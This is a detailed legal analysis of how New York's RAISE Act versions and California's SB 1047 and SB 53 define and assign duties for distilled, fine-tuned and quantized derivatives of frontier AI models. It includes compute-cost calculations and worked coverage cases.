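The New York State Senate's text as introduced defined a large developer as a person who had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. The $5 million condition had almost no effect, because a company could meet the $100 million condition without it only by training at least 21 frontier models that each cost $5 million or less. The Senate's A print kept both conditions and changed the definition of compute cost only by requiring "published" market prices.

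Under both early texts, every model that a large developer distilled from a qualifying teacher was a frontier model, even if the training cost $500. The developer needed a written safety protocol before deploying the model, and "deploy" included internal use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. It would therefore have needed a protocol before using such a model to sort company email.

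The B print of the RAISE Act moved the $5 million cost floor into the distillation clause, where it could exclude distilled models below that cost. The change helped large developers, because startups with a single distilled model had no duties under any print of the bill.

| Model distilled from a qualifying teacher | As introduced and A print | B print |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer's student, costing $2 million | Covered, with duties | Not a frontier model |
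| Large developer's student, costing $8 million | Covered, with duties | Covered, with duties |
| Startup's only frontier model, costing $6 million | Frontier model, but no duties | Frontier model, but no duties |

The B print's narrower definition of compute cost also affected the two $100 million tests. Under the earlier wording, a regulator could have argued that the computing "used in training a model" included failed runs and experiments. A model with $70 million of those and an $80 million successful run would then have passed the cost test for a frontier model, at $150 million. Under the B print, only the $80 million counted, so the model failed that test and couldn't serve as a qualifying teacher.

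### The startup objection

John Eden, a lawyer at the firm BurgherGray, made the fullest case against the clause, calling it a "knowledge distillation trap" in *New York's RAISE Act*. Eden wrote that a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation would have to write safety protocols for events that kill or seriously injure 100 people, review the protocols every year, keep records for five years and report incidents. Eden added that a $1 million fine, trivial for a giant company, could threaten a startup's survival.

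The signed act did not have this effect. Eden's startup would have made a frontier model if it spent slightly more than $5 million, but all of the act's duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million in total compute cost on frontier models. That is more than three times the startup's entire capital. On the day the bill passed, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, described it as a law only for companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models.

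Eden's alert also contradicts itself. It notes that the act applies to large developers and defines them by the replacement's $500 million revenue test. A startup far below that threshold would be exempt under that description too. The alert mistakenly treats the definition of a frontier model as if it determined who had duties.

A less obvious way for a smaller company to become a large developer was to accumulate spending. The act set no time limit on the $100 million total. Even without training a model with 10^26 operations, a company that specialized in distillation would have passed that total by making eleven student models at $10 million each, though by then it would hardly have been a startup.

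The other way was by purchase. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the act treated the buyer as the large developer, even if the buyer had spent nothing on training. A startup that bought a $6 million student model outright from a large company would apparently have taken on the full set of duties. Eden's concern is justified in that case, and a drafter could address it by applying the spending test to buyers as well.

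### Outsiders who distilled a frontier model

The $100 million test created a more serious gap for well-funded companies that copied someone else's model, because only spending on frontier models counted toward it. Suppose a company spent $500 million training a series of models, each with slightly under 10^26 operations, and then $30 million distilling a rival's flagship. The student would be a frontier model, but the company would have spent only $30 million on frontier models, so it would have had no duties under the Act. New York would have required a safety protocol for the flagship but not for the student, even if the two were equally capable.

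The clause could still have affected such copying indirectly, through the duties of the teacher's developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether someone could use the model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A student costing more than $5 million was a frontier model, so the tests had to consider distillation by outsiders, including those with no duties of their own. SB 1047 required a similar assessment, but only for students large enough to be covered models. The New York bill as introduced would also have covered cheap students, because it referred to the creation of "another foundation model".

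A large developer might also have had to tell the state when an outsider distilled its model. The act's list of safety incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A campaign like the one Anthropic described in February 2026, which used fraudulent accounts, was plainly unauthorized, but whether it met the risk condition would have depended on what the accounts collected.

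The replacement doesn't include these provisions. Under the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828, unauthorized access is a critical safety incident only if it involves the model's weights and results in death or bodily injury. Someone who distills a model through its commercial interface doesn't access the weights.

### Why the clause disappeared

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote this passage and say that technology companies lobbied hard for a milder law. Her complaint would fit a phrase like "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the passages of the memorandum that they and DWT quote don't mention distillation, and neither do the ten findings at the start of S. 8828.

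The most likely explanation for the distillation clause's absence is how the negotiations began. City & State (2025) reports that Hochul opened by proposing a complete rewrite, nearly identical to California's SB 53. SB 53 has no distillation clause, so the sponsors would have had to negotiate to add New York's back. They did secure some additions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The clause's absence doesn't show whether anyone considered it on its merits and rejected it.

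The memorandum did cover one kind of derived model, a frontier model modified by an unaffiliated third party. In that case, the original developer's incident report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. That provision isn't in S. 8828, which only lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more.

### Eight days in force

The clause was briefly in force because the bill replacing it, S. 8828, reached Hochul after the signed act's start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the signed act as in force from March 19, 2026, and AI Law Wiki dates the legislature's delivery of S. 8828 to March 20.

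Section 3 of S. 8828 immediately moved the signed act's start date to January 1, 2027, but section 5 delays the repeal until the day the signed act "takes effect". That wording is awkward because the signed act had already taken effect when Hochul signed S. 8828 on March 27. The better reading is that section 3 reset the date first, suspending the old article until the repeal removes it on January 1, 2027. One could also argue that the condition was already met, so the repeal happened at once. The readings differ on when the new duties begin, and the state's official code follows the later date. On either reading, the distillation clause has had no force since March 27.

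The eight days between March 19 and March 27 could matter only to a company that was already a large developer. New York's General Construction Law generally preserves liability that arose before a repeal, so the attorney general could in theory pursue a large developer that released a new frontier model in that period without a published protocol. If the model was distilled, the state would also have to prove that it met each element of the definition, under a law that both houses had already voted to replace.

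### Summaries that combine versions

Many published summaries describe a law that never existed, because they take parts from different prints. The features in the table of prints make it possible to trace where each error came from:

- Cooley took the audit and employee protections from the A print. Its account of the "original" law also puts the $5 million in the definition of a large developer and gives the distillation clause no floor, as that print did.
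- DWT's alert, besides mixing the signed text with the replacement's fines, includes the audit from the A print or the bill as introduced. It also lists distillation among the criteria for being a large developer, an error that would make the startup objection correct.
- Eden combines the B print's distillation clause with the replacement's revenue test, fines and start date.
- Alston & Bird gives the signed act's start date of March 19, 2026, but says the act closely tracks California's, which is true only of the replacement.
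- Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts a computing threshold among the amendment's additions, although every earlier print already had the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Skadden's January 2026 note described the signed version of the distillation clause, which was still the enacted text at the time, but it omits the condition that the teacher model must have cost more than $100 million. Someone reading the note now could wrongly conclude that the clause is current law and that it covered more teacher models than it did.

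Some of these errors are understandable, because lawyers had to describe the law before they could read its final wording. In December 2025, the governor signed one version and announced her agreement to another that the legislature hadn't yet introduced. Anyone who cites the distillation clause should quote section 1420(6)(b) of S. 6953-B and state that S. 8828 repealed it.

### Later bills

Legislators in Massachusetts, like those in Illinois, have borrowed from California. Representative Cusack's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would add a "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" to a House bill. The amendment takes that title from California's law, and its opening definitions of an affiliate and an artificial intelligence model also follow California's. A legislature that starts from this text has to add a distillation clause itself, as New York's sponsors would have had to do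 in their negotiations with Hochul.

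## Who answers for a derived model

A law that covers derived models also has to specify who must test them, report incidents and pay penalties. The original developer may never hear what other people do with a copy of its model, and the people who modify it may know little about the underlying model. SB 1047 put most of the duties on the original developer. New York's first RAISE Act gave the original developer narrower duties, which ended if it sold the model outright. SB 53 and the replacement RAISE Act give the original developer no express duty for versions that other people make.

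| Question | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, first text | SB 53 and replacement RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the original developer test for changes by others? | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Must it guard against harm from others' versions? | Yes, with reasonable care | Only as a risk of releasing its own model | Not expressly |
| Does a small modifier have duties? | No | No | Apparently not |
| When does someone else take on the duties? | When their fine-tuning makes a new covered model | When they acquire all rights in the model | No express rule for handing them over |

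### The original developer's duties under SB 1047

Most of SB 1047's duties toward derivatives applied before release. In AGORA's copy of the final bill, the developer's safety protocol had to include a test of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The developer also had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards to keep the model and its derivatives from causing such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

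After release, the developer had to report safety incidents involving derivatives, and be able to shut them down, only if it controlled them. A company that hosted its customers' fine-tuned versions on its own servers would have needed a way to shut them all down, but not a way to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer.

The bill also required reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could trace a derivative's actions and any critical harm back to that derivative. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, explains that this is difficult because fine-tuning can remove the traces in a model's output that identify its base model. Someone could also fine-tune an open model to produce illegal images, then sell access to it while claiming it is the original, which could cause legal trouble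 for the original developer. Reliable attribution would therefore have protected careful developers too, but the bill named no method for it.

To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the market price of the model's training compute, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. The bill would have voided any contract term that passed this liability on to modifiers as a condition of using the model.

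Under the final text of SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility after a modifier crossed the fine-tuning threshold, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says that responsibility "switches over" to the modifier. The original developer's protocol would still have had to address the possibility of someone using its model to create another covered model. If the new model caused a disaster, the attorney general could have sued the modifier and also argued that the original developer had been careless in releasing the weights. Modifiers below the threshold would have had no duties under the bill, but ordinary negligence law would still have applied to them.

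### The dispute over open weights

Critics argued that these duties would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She wrote that after any misuse the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model". Because no developer can predict every use, she expected developers to "pull back and act defensively". She also argued that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete.

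In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said of companies releasing open code that it is "essentially impossible for them to track what changes are made". Lemley thought amendments had reduced the harm but compliance would still be a significant burden. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter from academics with 228 signatories, the first of them Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley, warned that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development".

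The industry's objections were usually more general. In letters quoted by The Markup (2024), Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and the incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders said its "vague language" could "kill California tech". Neither passage mentions derivatives, though Meta had an obvious interest in the rules for them because it develops the open-weight Llama models.

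The bill does not support Li's objection to the kill switch. By June 2024, two months before Li's article, the committee's version required developers to be able to shut down derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if they controlled them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no such switch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made the same point in a reply to Li. Customers who fine-tuned a model on its developer's servers faced a more realistic risk of a shutdown. A separate section required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model.

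The objection about liability was also overstated. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, stressed that developers only had to put "reasonable safeguards" in place, not eliminate the risk. Brookings says it misrepresents the bill to claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" the safety of every possible use. But it acknowledges that the May 16 version let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The fine-tuning threshold closed that gap in June for large modifiers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to support the bill, called it "a positive and reasonable step" (Bengio, 2024).

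Even so, the critics were right that the bill would have discouraged some releases. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and those people can often remove trained safeguards cheaply. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties once its safeguards were gone, reasonable care would probably have required removing the dangerous ability before release or keeping the weights private. Supporters could fairly answer that the bill was meant to discourage releasing such models.

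The harder cases are models whose worst-case abilities are uncertain. A developer could have fine-tuned such a model to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. But the bill didn't specify how much testing was enough, and with fines in the tens of millions of dollars, a cautious company might have kept a harmless model closed. A drafter could make the testing requirement clearer by naming tests that satisfy the duty or by having a regulator approve them.

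### Newsom's veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) doesn't take a side in this dispute or mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open weights. His main objection was that the bill chose models by cost and computing, and so covered only the largest. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

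Newsom's veto message comes closest to addressing derived models when it warns about smaller models. A distilled student is often a smaller, specialized model, and SB 1047 left most students out, so the warning supports covering more derived models. His point about high-risk settings suggests placing duties on whoever puts a model to use, which could include someone who modified it. Newsom also agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

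Critics of the derivative duties gained influence after the veto. Fortune (2024) reports that Newsom proposed a task force led by Li to develop new safeguards for future legislation. But nothing in his veto message shows that he rejected the bill because it made developers responsible for other people's versions of their models.

### New York's first text

The first RAISE Act had no category for derivative models, so it treated other people's changes as a risk of the original release. In the New York State Senate's signed text, a large developer "deployed" a frontier model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, and could not do so if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests in the developer's protocol had to cover modification, combination with other software, and the creation of another frontier model.

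New York was more lenient than SB 1047 when another person inflicted the harm. The act attributed that harm to the developer only if three conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

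Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, a stranger removes its refusals, and a third person uses that version to attack a power grid. The company could easily foresee that someone would remove the refusals, but proving that an attack on the grid was a *probable* consequence of the release would be much harder. The act also let the company argue that someone else was responsible. These provisions address much of Li's complaint about liability for unforeseeable misuse, and a drafter could add them to a bill like SB 1047. However, they might let a developer escape responsibility for a rare but catastrophic misuse, the kind of event that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

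The developer's duties passed to someone else only if the developer transferred all its rights in the model outright. A developer normally keeps its own rights under an open-weight license, so people who downloaded the weights would not have taken over the duties, however much they changed the model.

Even a buyer who acquired all the rights might not have been able to carry out the duties well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of an AI system does not by itself make the company responsible for parts it can't control. The New York clause made the buyer responsible for the whole model without requiring the seller to hand over training records or test results. If the model was a distilled student, the seller might also have kept the teacher, leaving the buyer unable to compare the two. A better clause would transfer the duties only if the seller handed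 over the training records and test results.

A developer might also have tried to escape its duties by transferring a risky model to a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate structures that companies set up to avoid liability. New York's first text had no such rule, although its definition of a person, like the one in the replacement text, might have covered a parent and subsidiary acting together.

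### Released weights under the current laws

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), does not address what others do with released weights. A large developer's framework has to cover security only for "unreleased model weights". Releasing weights does count as a deployment, which requires a transparency report.

A large developer could still have to consider other people's modifications when it assesses catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that deploying a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because deployment includes making a model available for modification, a careful assessment would include foreseeable changes such as the removal of safeguards. But the developer chooses its own methods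 and thresholds. If the assessment shows that a release is dangerous, SB 53 doesn't prohibit it, and only the developer's own framework might.

The incident-reporting rules are also unclear about modified copies. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If someone else modifies an open-weight model and that version causes a disaster, the original developer could argue that it is no longer one of "its" models. Whoever modified it usually isn't a frontier developer, so possibly nobody has to report the incident. A drafter could fix this by requiring the original developer to report any serious incident it learns of that involves a model descended from its own.

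New York's replacement act has the same gap and also drops the transfer clause. The New York State Senate's text requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but doesn't specify who takes over the other duties. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, and the seller could argue that the model is no longer its own.

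### The scholarly case for regulating modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares the main ways to assign these duties, focusing on the European Union and the United Kingdom. It defines downstream developers as those who modify another developer's model, including by connecting it to other software. They can undo the original developer's precautions. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to follow harmful instructions. In another study, most of the inexpensive post-training methods examined raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

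Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of real harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. That weakens the case for imposing duties on modifiers immediately.

**Duties on the original developer** keep the number of regulated companies small and place the work on those with the most money and expertise. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can vet customers, monitor their changes and cut off access. It loses most of these controls once the weights are public, and even a diligent developer can't anticipate every change. Strict duties could also push developers to forbid useful modifications or surveil their customers heavily.

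**Duties on the modifier** let a regulator act directly against the person who made a model more dangerous. They would also prevent a company from setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the company is forbidden to do itself. But modifiers are numerous and varied. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A small modifier may lack the information or skill to test a model properly, and the quality of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) could fall if many small companies had to produce them.

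A legislature could also leave the matter to voluntary guidance and tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. This would avoid burdening developers who make harmless changes to a model. But tort law compensates people only after they have been harmed, and a victim may struggle to prove which developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend a combination. Governments should publish guidance for both groups and require original developers to assess how others might modify their models. They should add duties for modifiers only if harm continues despite these measures. A modifier would then have duties if the original model was already regulated and either of two conditions applied:

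- The modifier knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to its safeguards.
- The modifier had other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, for example because the original developer had warned against it or because the modified model was much better at high-risk tasks.

Heavy use of computing could also count as a reason, and they suggest a high initial figure, such as 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. If that threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure for modifications would be 10^25, a third of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. Modifiers who met the test would have to register with a regulator and show either that their changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken measures to control it.

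This test separates two cases that SB 1047 treated alike. A person who spends $500 removing a regulated model's safeguards would have duties, while a hospital that spends $200,000 adapting the model to medical notes normally would not. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, but the hospital would have duties only if it had reason to suspect a serious risk.

The proposal would do little against people who intend harm, since they are unlikely to register and can work anonymously. It would mainly affect companies and hosting sites that want to stay within the law. Like SB 1047, it does not cover student models trained from random weights.

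Williams and colleagues compare AI with other industries with long supply chains. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft remains safe. By contrast, European rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives require the seller to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. The aviation rule depends on regulators having approved the original design, which none of the three American laws requires for AI models. The chemicals rule would suit a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers, but not one that lets anyone download the weights.

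### Dividing the duties

Two papers from 2026 also favor sharing responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models, so placing the full burden on one party makes that party liable for things it can neither know nor control. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* finds that several European laws share the principle that "responsibility follows realized control". The revised Product Liability Directive, for example, treats someone as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it on the market.

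Control is a useful guide to who should answer for a model, but it shifts when the developer releases the weights. Before release, only the original developer can test the model and decide whether to release it, so the law should require it to test versions deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. After release, the developer has no control over copies and could not meet a duty to monitor them or shut them down. Whoever runs a copy can shut it down, and whoever changes it is best placed to test the effects.

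Not every modifier needs the same duties as a frontier developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that modifiers at least spot-check the most important safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, and record which model they started from and what they changed. Legally requiring even that would be excessive for a hobbyist who never shares the result. A narrower rule could read: *a person who knowingly weakens a frontier model's safeguards and makes the modified model available to others must first test it for catastrophic risk and publish the results.* The rule would also need to exempt results that would help an attacker from publication, and ban release if the tests showed an unreasonable risk.

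For distilled models, the student's developer should have the main duties, because the teacher's developer usually can't examine the student. The teacher's developer can still make unauthorized copying harder by limiting access and closing fraudulent accounts. If one company trains both models, it can do all of this, so a law has no reason to divide the duties.

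## Deciding whether a particular model is covered

Applying these definitions to a real model requires facts about its history that no test of its abilities can supply. Two models can have the same size and test scores, yet a law may cover only the one that began with a frontier model's weights. The SB 53 results below describe current law, while those under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act matter mainly to people who want to reuse their wording.

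### The procedure

1. Find out how the developer made the model. Its weights may have begun as another model's weights, and its training data may include another model's output. Check for both.
2. Add up the compute. Keep separate totals for the original training run, the same developer's later training, training by other companies, and any work a teacher did during distillation, because the laws combine these differently. Without the developer's records, estimate six operations per weight for each token of training, and two per weight for each token a model only reads or writes. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, count only those.
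3. Price the compute at cloud rates from the start of training. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act require this step and SB 53 doesn't. If the developer recorded its chip-hours, price those directly.
4. Identify who trained the model, how much they had already spent on frontier models, and what they and their affiliates earned last year. Check the exemptions too. The New York State Senate's signed text excluded accredited universities doing academic research, and applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.
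5. Apply each definition, first to the model and then to the developer. A model can meet the definition of a frontier model while nobody has any duties for it.

### Converting dollars into operations

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for R1, and performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the top 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. It then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, or 7.2 × 10^17 per dollar.

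Late-2026 prices are higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. For the newer B200 chip, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 in late November. The last row of the table assumes that a B200 performs 9 × 10^14 operations per second, also about 40% of its top 16-bit speed.

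| Price per chip-hour | Operations per dollar | $5 million buys | 3 × 10^25 operations cost | 10^26 operations cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (DeepSeek's assumption) | 7.2 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^24 | $42 million | $139 million |
| $2.74 (H100, transactions) | 5.3 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^24 | $57 million | $190 million |
| $3.53 (H100, advertised) | 4.1 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^24 | $74 million | $245 million |
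| $9.52 (B200, implied) | 3.4 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^24 | $88 million | $294 million |

In a close case, the choice of price can decide whether a model is covered. A student model that took 2.3 × 10^24 operations to train would cost $4.4 million at the H100 transaction price and $5.6 million at the advertised one, so only the advertised price would put it above New York's $5 million floor. The first RAISE Act called for "average published market prices", which suggests advertised rates. SB 1047 omitted the word "published", so either figure would have been defensible. Both texts let the person training the model make the assessment, provided it was reasonable.

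#### When the dollar tests stop mattering

At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million if a chip-hour costs more than $1.44. All the H100 prices in the table are above that, and the B200 price is also well above the equivalent figure for its speed. At these prices, any model that passes the compute test also passes the $100 million test. Similarly, the $10 million condition for a new covered model under SB 1047 excludes nothing, because 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million only if a chip-hour cost under 48 cents.

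Low-precision training is an exception. An H100 can perform 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but both count equally under the laws. At 8 × 10^14 operations per second and $2.74 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $95 million, which is within the range of Jack Clark's 2024 estimates. An efficient developer could slightly exceed the compute threshold and still spend too little to meet the cost test.

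Two cost thresholds still affect which models are covered at any realistic price of computing. SB 1047's derivative clause excluded fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, regardless of the number of operations. New York's distillation clause set a $5 million minimum but no compute threshold for the student model, so higher chip prices brought smaller student models within the clause.

The six cases below use $2 per chip-hour, except where a different price would change the answer. Cases that need a frontier model use a hypothetical one with 400 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Training it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost $167 million, enough to meet the thresholds in all three laws.

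### Case 1: a quantized copy

Someone reduces the frontier model from 16 bits per weight to 4, shrinking the file from 800 to 200 gigabytes. This takes hardly any computing, since even a method that passes a million tokens of sample text through the model needs only 8 × 10^17 operations, which cost about a dollar.

Under SB 1047, the copy would normally be a covered model derivative, and the original developer would be responsible for it. But some quantization methods use the sample text to adjust the weights so that rounding errors cancel out, and the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to additional data. On a literal reading, a copy made this way with a dollar's worth of computing would be a cheap fine-tune, which belonged to neither class. A court would probably have resisted that result, but a drafter can rule it out by listing quantized copies by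 name.

SB 53 counts the original's 1.2 × 10^26 operations toward the copy's total, so the copy is a frontier model. A hobbyist who made the copy is not a frontier developer, because they used almost no computing power. If the original developer releases the copy, it must decide whether the copy is a "substantially modified version" that needs a new transparency report. Similar benchmark scores would suggest that it isn't, but a marked drop in refusals could justify a report.

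The first RAISE Act would also have treated the quantized copy as a frontier model, because the copy's only training run was the original's. The copy would not have counted as a distilled model, since quantization doesn't train a new model on the old one's output. Only a large developer that deployed the copy would have had duties.

### Cases 2 and 3: two students of the same teacher

In case 2, a company trains a student with 8 billion randomly initialized weights on 15 trillion tokens. In case 3, the student has 70 billion weights and learns from the same text. In both cases, the 400-billion-weight teacher processes every token and outputs probabilities for the next one, and the student learns to match them.

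Training the smaller student takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, operations. Running the teacher on the training text takes 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, almost 17 times as many. For the larger student, running the teacher takes about twice as many operations as training the student.

| Computing counted | Operations | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
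|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight student alone | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1.0 million | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
| The same, with the teacher | 1.27 × 10^25 | $17.7 million | $24.2 million | $31.2 million |
| 70-billion-weight student alone | 6.3 × 10^24 | $8.8 million | $12.0 million | $15.4 million |
| The same, with the teacher | 1.83 × 10^25 | $25.4 million | $34.8 million | $44.9 million |

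SB 1047 would have covered neither student, because neither is a copy and both were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 doesn't cover them either, even if the teacher's reading is counted.

Only the first RAISE Act could have covered the two students. The larger student exceeds the $5 million floor at every price in the table, and would fall below it only if a chip-hour cost less than about $1.14. The smaller student exceeds the floor only if the teacher's reading counts as part of the student's "final training run", which the act left unclear. The company could also argue that the smaller student, with 8 billion weights, lacks "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a model 50 times its size. This would be harder to argue for the larger student.

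Even if the teacher's reading counts, the act doesn't specify how to divide its cost among students trained on the same stored probabilities. Suppose the company trains five 8-billion-weight students from one set. Charging the full $16.7 million to each student makes all five frontier models. Dividing it equally brings each student's total, including its own $1 million, to about $4.3 million, which is below the floor. With four students, each total would be about $5.2 million, just above the floor. A clause that counts the teacher's work therefore needs a rule for dividing the cost, and charging the full amount to every student is the hardest rule to avoid.

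If the teacher's computation is not counted, the $5 million floor sets a minimum size for coverage of a student trained on 15 trillion tokens. That minimum is 40 billion weights at $2 per chip-hour and about 23 billion at the advertised October 2026 price. The change in price would have changed which models are regulated without any change to the statute's wording.

The teacher also has to qualify. If the company had trained the same 400-billion-weight teacher on only 15 trillion tokens, it would have used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and no student of that teacher would have been a frontier model under the distillation clause.

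Several of these answers would change if the company had made the 8-billion-weight student by pruning the teacher, because the student would then have started from the teacher's weights. SB 53 would arguably count the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 operations and treat the student as a frontier model. Under SB 1047, the student would have been a fine-tuned copy. At a cost of $1 million, it would have been neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. At $17.7 million, which includes the teacher's reading, it would have been a covered model derivative.

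### Case 4: a model trained in two stages

A model receives 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. At $2 per chip-hour, the pretraining costs $111 million and the reinforcement learning costs $35 million.

If one company carries out both stages, SB 53 clearly covers the model and makes the company a frontier developer. The definition in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute includes a person who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power, so a company that planned both stages from the outset became a frontier developer when pretraining began. A company that only later decided on the second stage became a frontier developer when it made that decision.

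The company also needs to know whether its figure for reinforcement learning includes the computing used to generate attempts. The model generates many attempts at each task before training adjusts its weights, which can take a large share of the computing. If the attempts took 10^25 of the 2.5 × 10^25 operations, leaving them out would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning without limiting it to the operations that change the weights, so the attempts should count.

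SB 1047 would probably have covered the one-company version too, because reinforcement learning before release is an ordinary part of training a model. The first RAISE Act would have covered it unless "final training run" meant the last stage alone, which cost only $35 million.

Suppose one company releases the model after pretraining, and an unrelated company does the reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, the finished model is probably still a frontier model, but it apparently has no frontier developer, because neither company alone used 10^26 operations.

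SB 1047 would probably not have covered the two-company version, because the starting model was not a covered model and the second company's 2.5 × 10^25 operations were too few to create one. Under the first RAISE Act, the second company's compute cost would have been about $35 million, well short of the $100 million threshold. If the two companies had split the work by agreement, a regulator could have argued under either law that they were a single person, because both laws defined a person to include a group "acting in concert".

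### Case 5: a small firm's fine-tune

A small firm downloads the 400-billion-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it on 500 million tokens of legal documents. This takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations, one hundred-thousandth as many as the original training, and costs about $1,700.

Read literally, SB 1047 put the fine-tuned model in neither of its classes, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The firm would have had no duties under any reading of the bill.

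Under SB 53, the firm's version is still a frontier model if it remains general enough to be a foundation model. But on the natural reading of the law, the firm is not a frontier developer, because it used only a tiny part of the computing power that went into the model.

The first RAISE Act would probably not have treated the firm's version as a frontier model in its own right. The Act's definition of compute cost depended on "the person doing the training", and this firm spent $1,700. Even if the model had qualified, the firm was far below the $100 million threshold for a large developer.

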